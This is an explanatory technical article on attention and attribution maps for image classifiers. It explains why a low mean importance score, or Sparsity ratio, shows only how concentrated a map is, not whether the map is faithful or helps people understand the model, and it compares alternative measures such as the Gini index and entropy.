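# Sparsity of attention and importance maps: what a low mean importance score shows about a model, and what it does not

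## Importance maps and three meanings of "the model looks at few regions"

An importance map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, each showing how much one region mattered to a machine-learning model. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map, with higher numbers shown brighter. Most work on these maps concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image and return a score for every class on a fixed list. When only a small spot is bright, people tend to say that the model "looks at few regions". To quantify this, they rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and take its average, the mean importance score. They treat a low average as a sign of focus, and often treat focus as a sign of interpretability. But "looks at few regions" can mean at least three different things, and the average is directly relevant to only one of them.

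### From pixels to attention weights

Many of these maps come from vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into square patches. An image *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, with patches *P* pixels on a side, gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies this list of values by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The resulting vector is the patch's token.

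The model adds one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. Information from the patches flows into it layer by layer, and a final layer computes the class scores from it alone.

At the start a patch token carries information about its own patch and nothing else. Attention layers do the mixing, and Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, set out the arithmetic. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one raw score per token, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the raw scores *z* into weights *a*:

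*a*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

The layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the sum to update the token.

Softmax weights sum to 1, so one patch can gain weight only if others lose it. If four patches have raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Doubling all the scores raises the first weight to about 0.98. No weight reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) counts this as a limitation and proposes sparsemax, which can return exact zeros.

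An attention map shows only a small part of a model's attention weights. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers, each with 12 heads (parallel copies of the attention step, with their own learned matrices), so a single photograph yields 144 tables of weights, each 197 by 197. Making one picture from these tables requires choosing which weights to keep and how to combine them. Dallain and colleagues usually take the last layer of their network and keep only the class token's row. They drop the class token's weight on itself and arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid. This gives one grid per head, so at each position they keep the highest value across heads; averaging the heads is another common choice. *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) keeps the heads separate and enlarges each grid to the size of the photograph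 by copying the nearest value, which makes a larger picture from the same 196 numbers.

Some classifiers use an attention pooling layer instead of a class token. A learned query, the same for every image, scores the network's output patch tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the tokens goes to the classifier. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) uses the simplest version, with one query and one head, as a baseline in experiments that include bird photographs. A pooling map is more directly tied to the output than an attention row from the middle of a network, because its weights are the proportions in which the patch tokens enter the classifier. However, these are proportions of tokens, and by this stage every token also contains information from other patches.

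*Introduction to Attention Maps*, a teaching page from XAI Tutorials, describes an attention map as showing how much importance a model gives to parts of its input. This is the usual reading, but researchers have long disputed whether a weight inside the network should be called "importance".

### Attribution maps

An attribution map is computed from outside the network, by taking gradients or altering the image, rather than read from the network's own attention weights. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, describe the main families. Grad-CAM is a class activation method for convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters over the image to produce a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It computes the gradient of one class's score with respect to these grids, meaning how much the score would change if the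 values in a grid changed slightly, then uses the gradients to weight the grids and adds them up. RISE needs no access to the network's interior. It covers random parts of the image, records the class score each time, and assigns each position the average drop in score when that position was covered. Even on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, this took about 8,000 runs of a standard convolutional network for one image.

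Both methods start from a named class, so Grad-CAM can produce different maps for "puffin" and "razorbill" from the same image. The class token's row of attention weights is the same for every class, and a network can produce it without having learned any classes. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a vision transformer called DINO without labels, and its last-layer attention maps still pick out objects in the scene. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also reports that these maps often highlight the salient object, but adds that they are noisy. Such a map may show clearly where the bird is, but it cannot show why a classifier chose "puffin", because no classifier was involved in producing it.

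### One bright beak, three claims

Suppose a bird classifier correctly labels a photograph of a puffin on a rock, and its importance map is dark except for a few patches over the beak. Such a map is realistic. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) trained a pooling layer with eight queries on top of a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change), and individual queries consistently attended to tails, beaks or feet across images.

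The weakest claim about the puffin map is that most of its score lies on few patches. This is concentration, a property of the map that one can check from its 196 scores alone. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, show how little concentration can have to do with the network. They took one attribution map of a bird photograph, multiplied its scores by different constants and applied softmax each time. The larger the constant, the more the bright area shrank towards a point, which changed the Sparsity ratio, their proposed measure of focus. The order of the scores, the classifier and its decision all stayed the same.

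A concentrated map also need not highlight anything a person would recognise. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that in transformers trained with explicit supervision, attention in the middle and final layers forms sparse repeating patterns "with seemingly no spatial meaning", which are much the same across heads and layers.

People usually want to make a stronger claim, that the classifier's output depends on few regions of the photograph. This is reliance, a property of the model. If the classifier relies only on the puffin's beak, the "puffin" score should stay high when everything except the beak is painted over, and it should fall when only the beak is painted over. If the score falls in both tests, the beak is one of the regions the classifier uses, perhaps among many. If the score stays high in both, the beak is enough, but other regions, such as the orange feet, may be enough too. Both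 tests require running the network again on altered images, and calculations on the original map can't replace them.

*Attention, Please!* replaced the attention weights of one query at a time (or one head at a time, in rival designs) with uniform ones, so that every patch counted equally, and measured how far accuracy fell on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell further for queries whose attention was less spread out and lay more within the labelled box around the object. In this experiment, then, sharper attention went with more influence on the output. But the replacement changes weights in the pooling layer and leaves the pixels unchanged, so although it shows that the classifier needed a query's particular weighting, it does not show that the classifier could have done without the rest of the picture.

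Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depended on. The small bright spot in the puffin map shows that the classifier relied on few regions only if the map is faithful. If the classifier uses the beak, the feet and the outline of the body together, a faithful map is spread out, and it is better than a concentrated one. A low mean importance score is therefore not a merit in itself, because it could come from an accurate map of a model that relies on few regions or a misleading map of a model that relies on many.

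The third claim is about the person who sees the map. Gomez and Mouchère define interpretability as a system's capacity to make a human understand its decisions, so by that definition the puffin map has to help its viewer understand the classifier's decisions. After seeing a few such maps, a birdwatcher should be better at, for example, predicting how the classifier will label the next photograph or noticing when it is wrong. This could fail even if the map is concentrated and the classifier does rely on the beak. The map shows a location but not whether the beak's colour, its depth, or the edge where it meets the white face mattered, and someone who guesses wrong among these will predict the classifier's labels badly.

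Plausibility is the degree to which a map looks right to a person. A map can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise puffins by the sea behind them. A faithful map would highlight the water and look like an error, while a map that highlighted the beak would look excellent but misrepresent the model. Gomez and Mouchère therefore object to tests that score a map by how well it covers the object, because such tests penalise a faithful map of a bad classifier.

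*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) tests faithfulness by altering the image and measuring how the class score changes, and tests plausibility separately by comparing maps with records of where people looked. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the attribution method AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion score than attention rollout, which multiplies attention tables through the layers (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better). It did worse on similarity to human gaze (0.551 against 0.647, where higher is better). This result should be read cautiously, because the deletion gap is much smaller than the variation between images, and AttnLRP did far worse than rollout on the insertion score, a companion test of faithfulness. Still, a method's rank on one kind of test is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

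*Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes a high-resolution attribution method, calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing maps and warns against replacing it with deletion and insertion scores. The concern is reasonable, because those scores rely on images with pieces missing, which can make a network behave oddly. Relying on visual assessment instead is harder to defend, because a viewer who does not already know what the classifier depends on can judge only whether a map looks plausible. Gomez and Mouchère add that conclusions drawn by eye depend largely on the researcher and on which images the researcher picked.

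### How sparsity came to stand for interpretability

People associated "few" with "understandable" before these maps existed, partly because a person can keep three reasons in mind but not two hundred. Statistics gave the association a firmer basis with linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. An input with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the output, and a model with five nonzero coefficients can be written in full on five lines. A deep network has millions of parameters and, as Gomez and Mouchère note, nobody can read its decisions off them in that way.

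LIME, an attribution method in their survey, tries to explain the network's output with a linear model because linear models are easy to interpret. It divides a picture into superpixels (irregular clumps of neighbouring pixels), greys out random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the network's scores. This takes about 15,000 runs of the network per image. To keep the explanation simple, LIME limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero weight and selects them with the lasso, a regression technique that drives weak coefficients to zero.

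Work on attention took up the same idea. Martins and Astudillo present exact zeros as a way to identify which variables may be relevant to a decision, "making the model more interpretable". Gomez and colleagues are more cautious when they introduce their Sparsity ratio. They write that one could argue that a map with a precise focus is "easier to understand for humans", but that an experiment with users still has to test this. Ayyar and colleagues filter attention maps down to the strongest patches, partly to make them easy for a human viewer to understand. They measure human gaze, which shows where people look in a picture but not what they learn from a map.

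The case for sparse models weakens as it is extended from linear models to LIME and then to attention maps. In a linear model, if few coefficients are nonzero, few inputs influence the output. In LIME, this holds for the surrogate model, which only approximates the network around a single image. In an attention map, a dark patch has a small weight at one layer, but its content may have reached the output through other tokens. The case for sparse models therefore applies to a sparse map only if someone has shown that the dark patches had little effect on the output. The mean importance score cannot show this, because it is computed from the map alone and measures only how concentrated the map is. Three further questions are whether a low score is also evidence that the classifier relied on the bright patches, that they were the right patches, and that a person understands the decision better.

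## How the mean importance score is computed

Gomez and colleagues define the Sparsity ratio of a map *S* as its highest score divided by its average score:

Sparsity = *S*ₘₐₓ / *S*ₘₑₐₙ

One method may return scores between 0 and 0.01 and another between −40 and 300, so they first put every map on the same scale. Min–max normalisation subtracts the lowest score from every score and then divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest:

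*S*′ = (*S* − *S*ₘᵢₙ) / (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*ₘᵢₙ)

The highest score is now 1, so the ratio becomes 1 / *S*′ₘₑₐₙ, where *S*′ₘₑₐₙ is the mean importance score. For any one map, each number can be calculated from the other. For example, a mean of 0.25 gives a ratio of 4, and a mean of 0.05 gives a ratio of 20.

A rescaled map always has at least one patch at 1 and one at 0, so the mean on a grid of *N* patches lies between 1/*N* and (*N* − 1)/*N*. For 196 patches, that range is about 0.005 to 0.995. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio ignores the class score, and they meant it to accompany tests that use the score.

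### Area and brightness

Suppose the map of the puffin photograph contains only zeros and ones, with 12 of its 196 patches at 1. Its mean is 12/196, or about 0.06, which means the map marks about 6% of the picture. Most maps are graded, though, and their mean is the share of patches with a score above zero multiplied by the average score of those patches. A map with a few high-scoring patches can therefore have the same mean as one with many low-scoring patches.

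For example, a map with one patch at 1, 22 patches at 0.5 and the rest at 0 also has a mean of 0.06. A map with one patch at 1 over the beak, one at 0 and the other 194 at about 0.057 has the same mean. The scores in this second map add up to about 12, and the 194 faint patches contribute about 11 of that, though most people would call the map focused because the beak is the only bright spot. If a patch's importance is the drop in the "puffin" score when that patch is covered, the faint patches together could matter far more than the beak.

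A low mean guarantees that most patches score far below the highest-scoring one, but not that the importance is concentrated in a few patches. With a mean of 0.06, at most about 12% of the patches can reach half the top score.

The average also depends on how a method spaces its scores. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) raised to the power 1/8 every score in a map from Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM. This keeps the pixels in the same order but lifts a score of 0.1 to 0.75, so the average rises steeply. Their composite measure, which penalises a high average, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Averaging the scores makes sense only if a patch at 0.5 mattered half as much as a patch at 1, which can't be checked from the map alone.

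### Values for eleven maps of birds

Gomez and colleagues computed the ratio on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Six of their maps are for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Five of those come from attribution methods, and Gomez and colleagues label the sixth only "AM". Another five maps come from networks that produce their own maps while classifying. The right-hand column of the table is one divided by the ratio.

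| Source of the map | Sparsity ratio | Approximate mean importance score |
|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA (own map) | 16.02 | 0.06 |
| ProtoTree (own map) | 13.75 | 0.07 |
| B-CNN (own map) | 12.74 | 0.08 |
| Ablation-CAM on ResNet50 | 8.54 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ on ResNet50 | 6.73 | 0.15 |
| RISE on ResNet50 | 6.63 | 0.15 |
| IBP (own map) | 6.56 | 0.15 |
| Score-CAM on ResNet50 | 5.96 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | 5.28 | 0.19 |
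| "AM" on ResNet50 | 4.04 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet (own map) | 2.18 | 0.46 |

These means are approximate because Gomez and colleagues give one ratio per method and do not say how they combined the photographs. Converting an average ratio back to a mean can give a lower figure than averaging the means directly. For example, two photographs whose maps have means of 0.05 and 0.50 have ratios of 20 and 2. The ratios average 11, which converts to a mean of 1/11, or about 0.09, but the average of the two means is 0.275, three times as high. If Gomez and colleagues averaged the ratios, the true average means are at least as high as the figures in the table, and could be well above them because a few very sharp maps pull the average ratio up.

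The six ResNet50 rows describe the same network, yet their means run from 0.12 to 0.25. That spread comes from the different ways of making the map, so it can't show that the network uses more or fewer regions. The ratio doesn't follow accuracy either. B-CNN and ProtoPNet both classify 84.8% of the birds correctly, but their ratios differ almost sixfold.

BR-NPA, at the top of the table, is an attention model that the same three researchers built earlier with a colleague. ProtoPNet, at the bottom, classifies a photograph by comparing its parts with example parts learned in training. ProtoPNet's score of 0.46 is close to the 0.5 expected from a map of random numbers between 0 and 1, which Domeniconi and colleagues use as a control.

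ProtoPNet and BR-NPA each produce several maps per photograph, but Gomez and colleagues scored only the first, which they treated as the most important. They say the others should count too. The scores therefore don't show that ProtoPNet's maps are random or that BR-NPA uses only 6% of each photograph. If BR-NPA's first map covers the beak and its second covers the feet, the network uses more of the bird than the table suggests.

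### How a flat map comes out sharp

Min–max normalisation changes the ratio of the highest score to the mean unless the lowest score is already 0. (If all the scores are equal, the rescaled ratio is undefined.) For example, if four patches have scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the ratio is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Normalisation turns the difference of 0.01, which might be noise, into a difference of 1, giving scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.25 and their ratio is 4, the highest possible with four patches.

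In terms of the original scores, the rescaled ratio is (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*ₘᵢₙ) / (*S*ₘₑₐₙ − *S*ₘᵢₙ). Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, which is useful when a method's zero point is arbitrary but misleading when zero means "no effect". Suppose covering one of the four patches lowers the "puffin" score by 0.51, and covering any of the other three lowers it by 0.50. The classifier depends on all four almost equally, but the ratio is 4, the same as if only one patch mattered.

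Researchers still rescale attention maps this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) applies the min–max formula to the attention weights of each head in each layer before overlaying them on the image. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) averages the class token's attention over heads, enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it. It then draws boxes around the regions that exceed each of several thresholds, to check how well the boxes match the labelled objects.

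The rescaling works for display and for drawing boxes, but it gives every map its own scale, so brightness cannot be compared between maps. A patch with an attention weight of 0.0052 in a nearly uniform map is exactly as bright as a patch with a weight of 0.8 in a sharply peaked one. A mean computed from the rescaled maps does not reflect that difference.

### How one patch can set the result

Because the scores are rescaled so that the highest is 1, a single extreme patch can change the mean more than all the others together. For example, if four of 16 patches score 1 and the other twelve score 0, the mean is 0.25. If one of the zeros rises to 10, rescaling sets that patch to 1 and reduces the original four to 0.1 each, so the mean falls to 1.4/16, or about 0.09. By this measure the map is almost three times as focused, although it now marks five patches instead of four.

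A single very low score can likewise raise the mean sharply. If one of the zeros drops to −10 instead, rescaling lifts the eleven remaining zeros to 0.91 and the mean to 0.88. Before rescaling, the other fifteen scores are the same in all three maps.

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, ran into this problem with time series such as heart recordings and engine noise. In one of their representations, they shift each series so that its minimum is zero and store the old minimum in an extra position at the end. Changing that entry shifts the whole series, so most attribution methods give it a very large score. Rezaei and Liu leave that score out. If they had kept it, rescaling would have pushed the scores of all the real time steps towards 0, and the explanations would have looked sparse for a reason unrelated to the signal.

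Something similar may happen with attention maps. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) describes attention in a plain vision transformer as peaked and "winner-takes-all", and proposes a modified attention layer that spreads weight more evenly over the patches of the object. The paper measures focus by comparing attention on the object with attention on the background, and the modified network does better on this measure when only the stronger weights are counted. The mean importance score could well rank the two networks in the opposite order, because a few dominant patches lower the mean wherever they are in the image. Capping the highest scores before rescaling would limit the effect of such patches, but the result would then depend on the chosen cap.

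### Attention weights always average 1/*N*

Averaging the raw softmax attention weights avoids the problems of rescaling, but the average doesn't show how sparse the attention is. The weights sum to 1, so their mean over *N* patches is 1/*N*, whether one patch has all the weight or every patch has the same amount. For 196 patches, the mean is always about 0.0051.

The same holds for any set of shares. *LoopVL* (2026), which studies a vision-language model, divides each image token's attention weight by the total over all image tokens, so the shares sum to 1. It then uses entropy and the Gini index to measure how evenly the shares are spread, and does not use their average.

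Two common ways of making an attention map let the raw average vary, but for reasons other than focus. The first drops the class token's weight on itself, so the remaining weights sum to less than 1. If that weight is 0.4, the 196 patches average 0.0031, which reflects only how much weight was dropped. The second keeps the highest value across heads at each position, so the total depends on how much the heads disagree. For twelve heads, the total is 1 if they are identical and 12 if each puts all its weight on a different patch.

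Min–max normalisation makes the average informative again, but less so than one might hope. Since the raw average is always 1/*N*, the mean importance score of a softmax map is

(1/*N* − *a*ₘᵢₙ) / (*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*ₘᵢₙ)

where *a*ₘₐₓ and *a*ₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest weights. Only two of the 196 weights appear in it. In most attention maps the smallest weight is close to zero, and then the Sparsity ratio is roughly *N* times the largest weight.

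Two maps of 196 patches can have the same mean importance score, 0.051, but distribute attention differently. In the first, ten patches have a weight of 0.10 each, which is all the attention, and the rest have practically none. In the second, one patch has 0.10, one has practically none, and the other 194 share the remaining 0.90 equally, so the ten highest patches hold about 14% of the attention. For a map made of softmax weights from a single head, or from an average of heads, a low mean importance score therefore shows that one patch has a large weight compared with the average, but almost nothing about the others.

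### Scores below zero and maps without a range

Many attribution methods give negative scores to regions that count against a class. Suppose that in a 16-patch map two patches over the puffin's beak have a score of 4, one patch over a passing gull has −4, and the other thirteen have 0. What the mean importance score comes to depends on what one does with the gull:

- Clipping negative scores to zero leaves only the beak, and the mean is 0.13.
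- Taking absolute values makes the gull as bright as the beak, and the mean is 0.19.
- Applying the min–max formula directly shifts everything upwards, so the gull becomes black and the thirteen patches with no effect become mid-grey. The mean is 0.53.

The same map has a Sparsity ratio of 8, 5.3 or 1.9. Class activation methods usually clip negative values to keep only the features that raise the class score, as Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. *H-Sets* (2026) takes absolute values before computing a Gini index, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it.

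*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) keeps the sign of each importance score. It covers squares of three sizes at every position in a picture, records the average drop in the predicted score, and rescales the results to between −1 and 1, with red for regions that raise the score and blue for regions that lower it. Keeping the sign suits the paper's purpose, which is only to display the map, but the mean of such a map would be misleading because positive and negative values cancel. For the 16-patch example, the mean would be 0.06.

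Clipping can be the right choice for finding which patches supported "puffin", and taking absolute values can be right for finding which patches influenced it at all. The direct shift is hard to defend for scores of this kind because it gives medium importance to patches that had no effect. The formula in Gomez and colleagues' paper applies this shift to any map with negative scores, unless someone clips them first.

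If every patch in a map has the same score, the mean importance score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The result then depends on the convention the software uses. Rezaei and Liu set such a map to all ones, which makes it as unfocused as possible. A program that adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero returns all zeros, and the resulting mean of 0 ranks the map as more focused than the sharpest possible map. Clipping can also produce an all-zero map, when every score is negative.

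An uninformative map can have an ordinary mean score. HalfCAM, one of the control maps of Domeniconi and colleagues, is 0.5 at every pixel except for one at 0 and one at 1. Because those two pixels already span the full range, min–max normalisation leaves the map unchanged, with a mean of 0.5.

### The same average under other names

Poppi and colleagues proposed much the same quantity in 2021 under the name Complexity, a year before Gomez and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied the sparsity of these maps. Poppi and colleagues define Complexity as the L1 norm of the map, which is the sum of the absolute scores, and they want it to be low. By this definition, a 224 by 224 pixel map could score as high as 50,176. But they must have divided by the number of pixels, because Fake-CAM, a useless map that they built with 1 at every pixel except one corner, gets a Complexity of 100.00 per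 cent.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Poppi and colleagues report a Complexity of 22.24 per cent for Grad-CAM, 42.05 for Score-CAM and 43.99 for Grad-CAM++, so Grad-CAM's maps are the most concentrated of the three. In the benchmark of Gomez and colleagues, which uses bird photographs, they are the least concentrated. Different photographs and differently trained networks may explain the reversal, but rescaling could too. Poppi and colleagues clip negative scores and do not mention subtracting the minimum. If a Grad-CAM++ map runs from 0.3 to 1 with an average of 0.44, subtracting the minimum and rescaling lowers the average to 0.20. Until someone computes both versions on the same maps, neither ranking reliably shows which method gives the more concentrated maps.

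Complexity has since become more common than the Sparsity ratio, mostly as one part of ADCC, a composite score from the same paper. ADCC also measures how much the class score drops when the classifier sees only the highlighted parts, and how stable the map is when recomputed on those parts. Fake-CAM's ADCC is almost zero because its Complexity is high, but HalfCAM got ADCC values comparable to those of real methods when Domeniconi and colleagues tried it on four networks.

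*DD-CAM* (2026) reports Complexity as the L1 norm of the normalised heat map, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports it as the L1 norm of the heat map. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) multiplies Complexity by 100 and describes it as a measure of how "cluttered" a map is. Domeniconi and colleagues scale each map from 0 to 1 and describe Complexity as the fraction of the map that is active, which is accurate only if the map contains only zeros and ones. Fewer papers use the ratio of the maximum score to the mean. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) do so in *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of explanation methods for object detectors. They compute the ratio from normalised scores, call it Sparsity, and treat a high value as a sign of a clearer map.

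Rezaei and Liu use a third form. They subtract each rescaled score from 1, add up the results, divide by *n* − 1 for a series with *n* time steps, and raise the result to a power greater than 1. For a long series, the value before applying the power is nearly one minus the mean importance score. They added the power because most explanations otherwise scored between 0.90 and 1 and were hard to compare. The choice of form affects how large a difference looks. Two maps with means of 0.05 and 0.01 look similar under one minus the mean, at about 0.95 and 0.99, but their Sparsity ratios are 20 and 100.

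Rezaei and Liu also report the score only where removing the highly scored inputs changed the classifier's label in at least half of the cases. LIME's explanations were very sparse, and most of them failed this check.

The names are also confusing because papers use them for different measures. *Top-GAP* (Nieradzik et al., 2024) reports the L1 value of class activation maps as "sparsity", so a lower number means a sparser map, the reverse of the Sparsity ratio. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which covers text explanations, Sparsity is the share of scores whose absolute value is at least 0.1. *JAFAR* (2025) writes Complexity as an L0 norm, the number of nonzero pixels. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses Complexity for the entropy of the map and Sparseness for its Gini index.

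The puffin map has 12 patches at 1 and the rest at 0, so its average score, its share of non-zero patches and its share of patches at 0.1 or more are all 0.06. The map with a bright dot in a faint haze also averages 0.06, but its share of non-zero patches is 0.995 and its share at 0.1 or more is 0.005.

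## Other measures of concentration, and where they disagree

Maps with the same mean importance score can distribute their scores very differently, and several other measures can distinguish them. For example, suppose two maps each cover a 4 by 4 grid of patches. In map A, one patch has a score of 1, one has 0 and the other fourteen have 3/14, or about 0.21. In map B, four patches have 1 and twelve have 0. Both maps have a total score of 4, a mean of 0.25 and a Sparsity ratio of 4. But the fourteen low-scoring patches in map A hold three quarters of its total, while four patches hold all of the total in map B.

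### Top-*k* shares and thresholds

Most of the alternatives ignore the sign of each score and turn it into a share of the total:

*p*ᵢ = |*S*ᵢ| / Σⱼ |*S*ⱼ|

The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest shares. With *k* = 4, it is 0.41 for map A and 1 for map B. With *k* = 1, it is 0.25 for both, because the brightest patch's share equals the Sparsity ratio divided by *N* when the lowest score is 0, as it always is after min–max normalisation. On a grid of a given size, the mean importance score therefore depends only on the brightest patch's share of the rescaled total.

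The threshold share is the fraction of patches with a rescaled score above a cut-off *t*. For map B it is 0.25 at any cut-off below 1. For map A it is 0.94 at a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.06 at a cut-off of 0.5, so which map looks more focused depends on the cut-off. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object to threshold counts for this reason. They also reject the simpler count of nonzero scores for noisy data, because a tiny score counts as much as a large one.

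### The Gini index

Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. To compute it for an importance map, sort the shares from smallest to largest, so that *p*₍₁₎ is the smallest and *p*₍N₎ the largest. Then

*G* = (2/*N*) Σᵢ *i* · *p*₍ᵢ₎ − (*N* + 1)/*N*

The sum is the average rank of the patches, weighted by their shares. In map B, the four bright patches have ranks 13 to 16, so the average rank is 14.5 and the index is 0.75. In map A, the average rank is 10.4 and the index is 0.23. The index is 0 if all patches are equal and 1 − 1/*N* if one patch has the whole total, or about 0.995 for 196 patches. A large map of random numbers between 0 and 1 has an index of about 0.33, which is a more useful baseline than 0.

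Hurley and Rickard describe the Gini index as an area. Counting patches from faintest to brightest, we can plot the percentage of the total score they hold against the percentage of patches counted. Equal scores give a straight diagonal line, and unequal scores give a curve below it. The Gini index is twice the area between the two. A top-*k* share corresponds to a single point on this curve, so two maps can have the same top-*k* share but different Gini indices.

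In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the index to measure the sparseness of attribution maps, and others have followed. *H-Sets* treats the index as a measure of how comprehensible an explanation is. The *Sparseness* page in the documentation for Xplique, a software library, states that a better explanation has a higher score. It also notes that the calculation needs neither the model nor its target labels, so a high score is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

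The choice between the Gini index and a threshold count can change a study's findings. *Gender Bias in Explainability* tested whether explanations of language models were equally complex for sentences about men and about women. On its GECO datasets, which contain pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered words, the Gini index differed significantly between the two groups in 70% of runs, and the threshold count in 49.5%. For the BERT language model with plain gradients, on the version of GECO where every gendered word changes, the index differed significantly in four of five runs and the count in none. A count changes only when a score crosses the cut-off, whereas the index also changes with smaller shifts. It is therefore unsurprising that the index showed more differences, but its greater sensitivity doesn't make those differences more important to a reader.

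### Entropy and the effective number of patches

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy of the patches' shares is 0 when one patch holds everything and ln *N* when all *N* patches have equal shares, so a low value means high concentration. A patch with a share of 0 adds nothing to the entropy. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed entropy as a measure of an explanation's complexity in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, arguing that people can't process much information at once. They treat complexity separately from faithfulness and point out that an explanation can use every feature and still be faithful.

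Dividing the entropy *H* by ln *N* gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. The exponential, exp(*H*), is the effective number of patches, which is easier to interpret. If *m* patches have equal scores and the rest score zero, the effective number is *m*. It is 4 for map B and 12.7 for map A.

| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean importance score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the brightest patch | 0.25 | 0.25 |
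| Share of the four brightest patches | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Patches above 0.1 | 94% | 25% |
| Patches above 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| Gini index | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of patches | 12.7 | 4 |

The gap can be much wider on a full-sized grid. The two softmax maps described earlier both have a mean importance score of 0.051, but the one with ten equal patches has an effective number of 10, while the one with a single bright patch has an effective number of about 159.

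Moving a small amount of score from a bright patch to a fainter one, without changing their order, lowers the Gini index and raises the entropy. The fall in the Gini index depends on how many places apart the two patches are in the ranking, while the rise in entropy depends on the ratio between their shares. Moving score from a very bright patch to the next brightest therefore hardly affects the Gini index, but it can raise the entropy considerably.

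Entropy also depends on how one combines maps. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, in which one explanation puts all its weight on the first feature and another puts all its weight on the second. Each explanation has an entropy of 0, the minimum, but the average of the two explanations has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum. Similarly, if twelve attention heads each put all their weight on a different patch, every head has an effective number of 1, but the averaged map has an effective number of 12. Someone could report either figure for the same layer.

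*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses entropy because picking out the features with the highest scores may not make an explanation simple. If their scores are nearly equal, none of them stands out. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how people read explanations, while entropy is calculated from each feature's share of the total score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the entropy definition of complexity convenient to compute but cautions that it may not match how people think of complexity.

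Applying min–max normalisation first can distort all of these measures. For the nearly flat map of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, rescaling raises the Gini index from 0.004 to 0.75 and cuts the effective number from almost 4 to 1. If zero means "no effect", the measures should be computed from the original scores.

### What a measure of sparsity should do

Hurley and Rickard, who work on signal processing, list six properties that a measure of sparsity should have. Four come from earlier work on inequality of wealth, which explains some of the names. The table shows what each property requires and how the Sparsity ratio behaves when computed with min–max normalisation, as Gomez and colleagues define it. This ratio was not among the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compared.

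| Property | Change to the scores | Sparsity should | The Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some score from a higher patch to a lower one, keeping their order | Fall | Can fall, stay the same or rise |
| Scaling | Multiply every score by the same positive number | Stay the same | Stays the same |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every score | Fall | Stays the same |
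| Cloning | Add an exact copy of all the scores | Stay the same | Stays the same |
| Bill Gates | Keep raising one score after it has become large | Rise | Rises, unless it is already at its maximum |
| Babies | Add a patch with a score of 0 | Rise | Rises if the lowest score is 0, but otherwise can fall |

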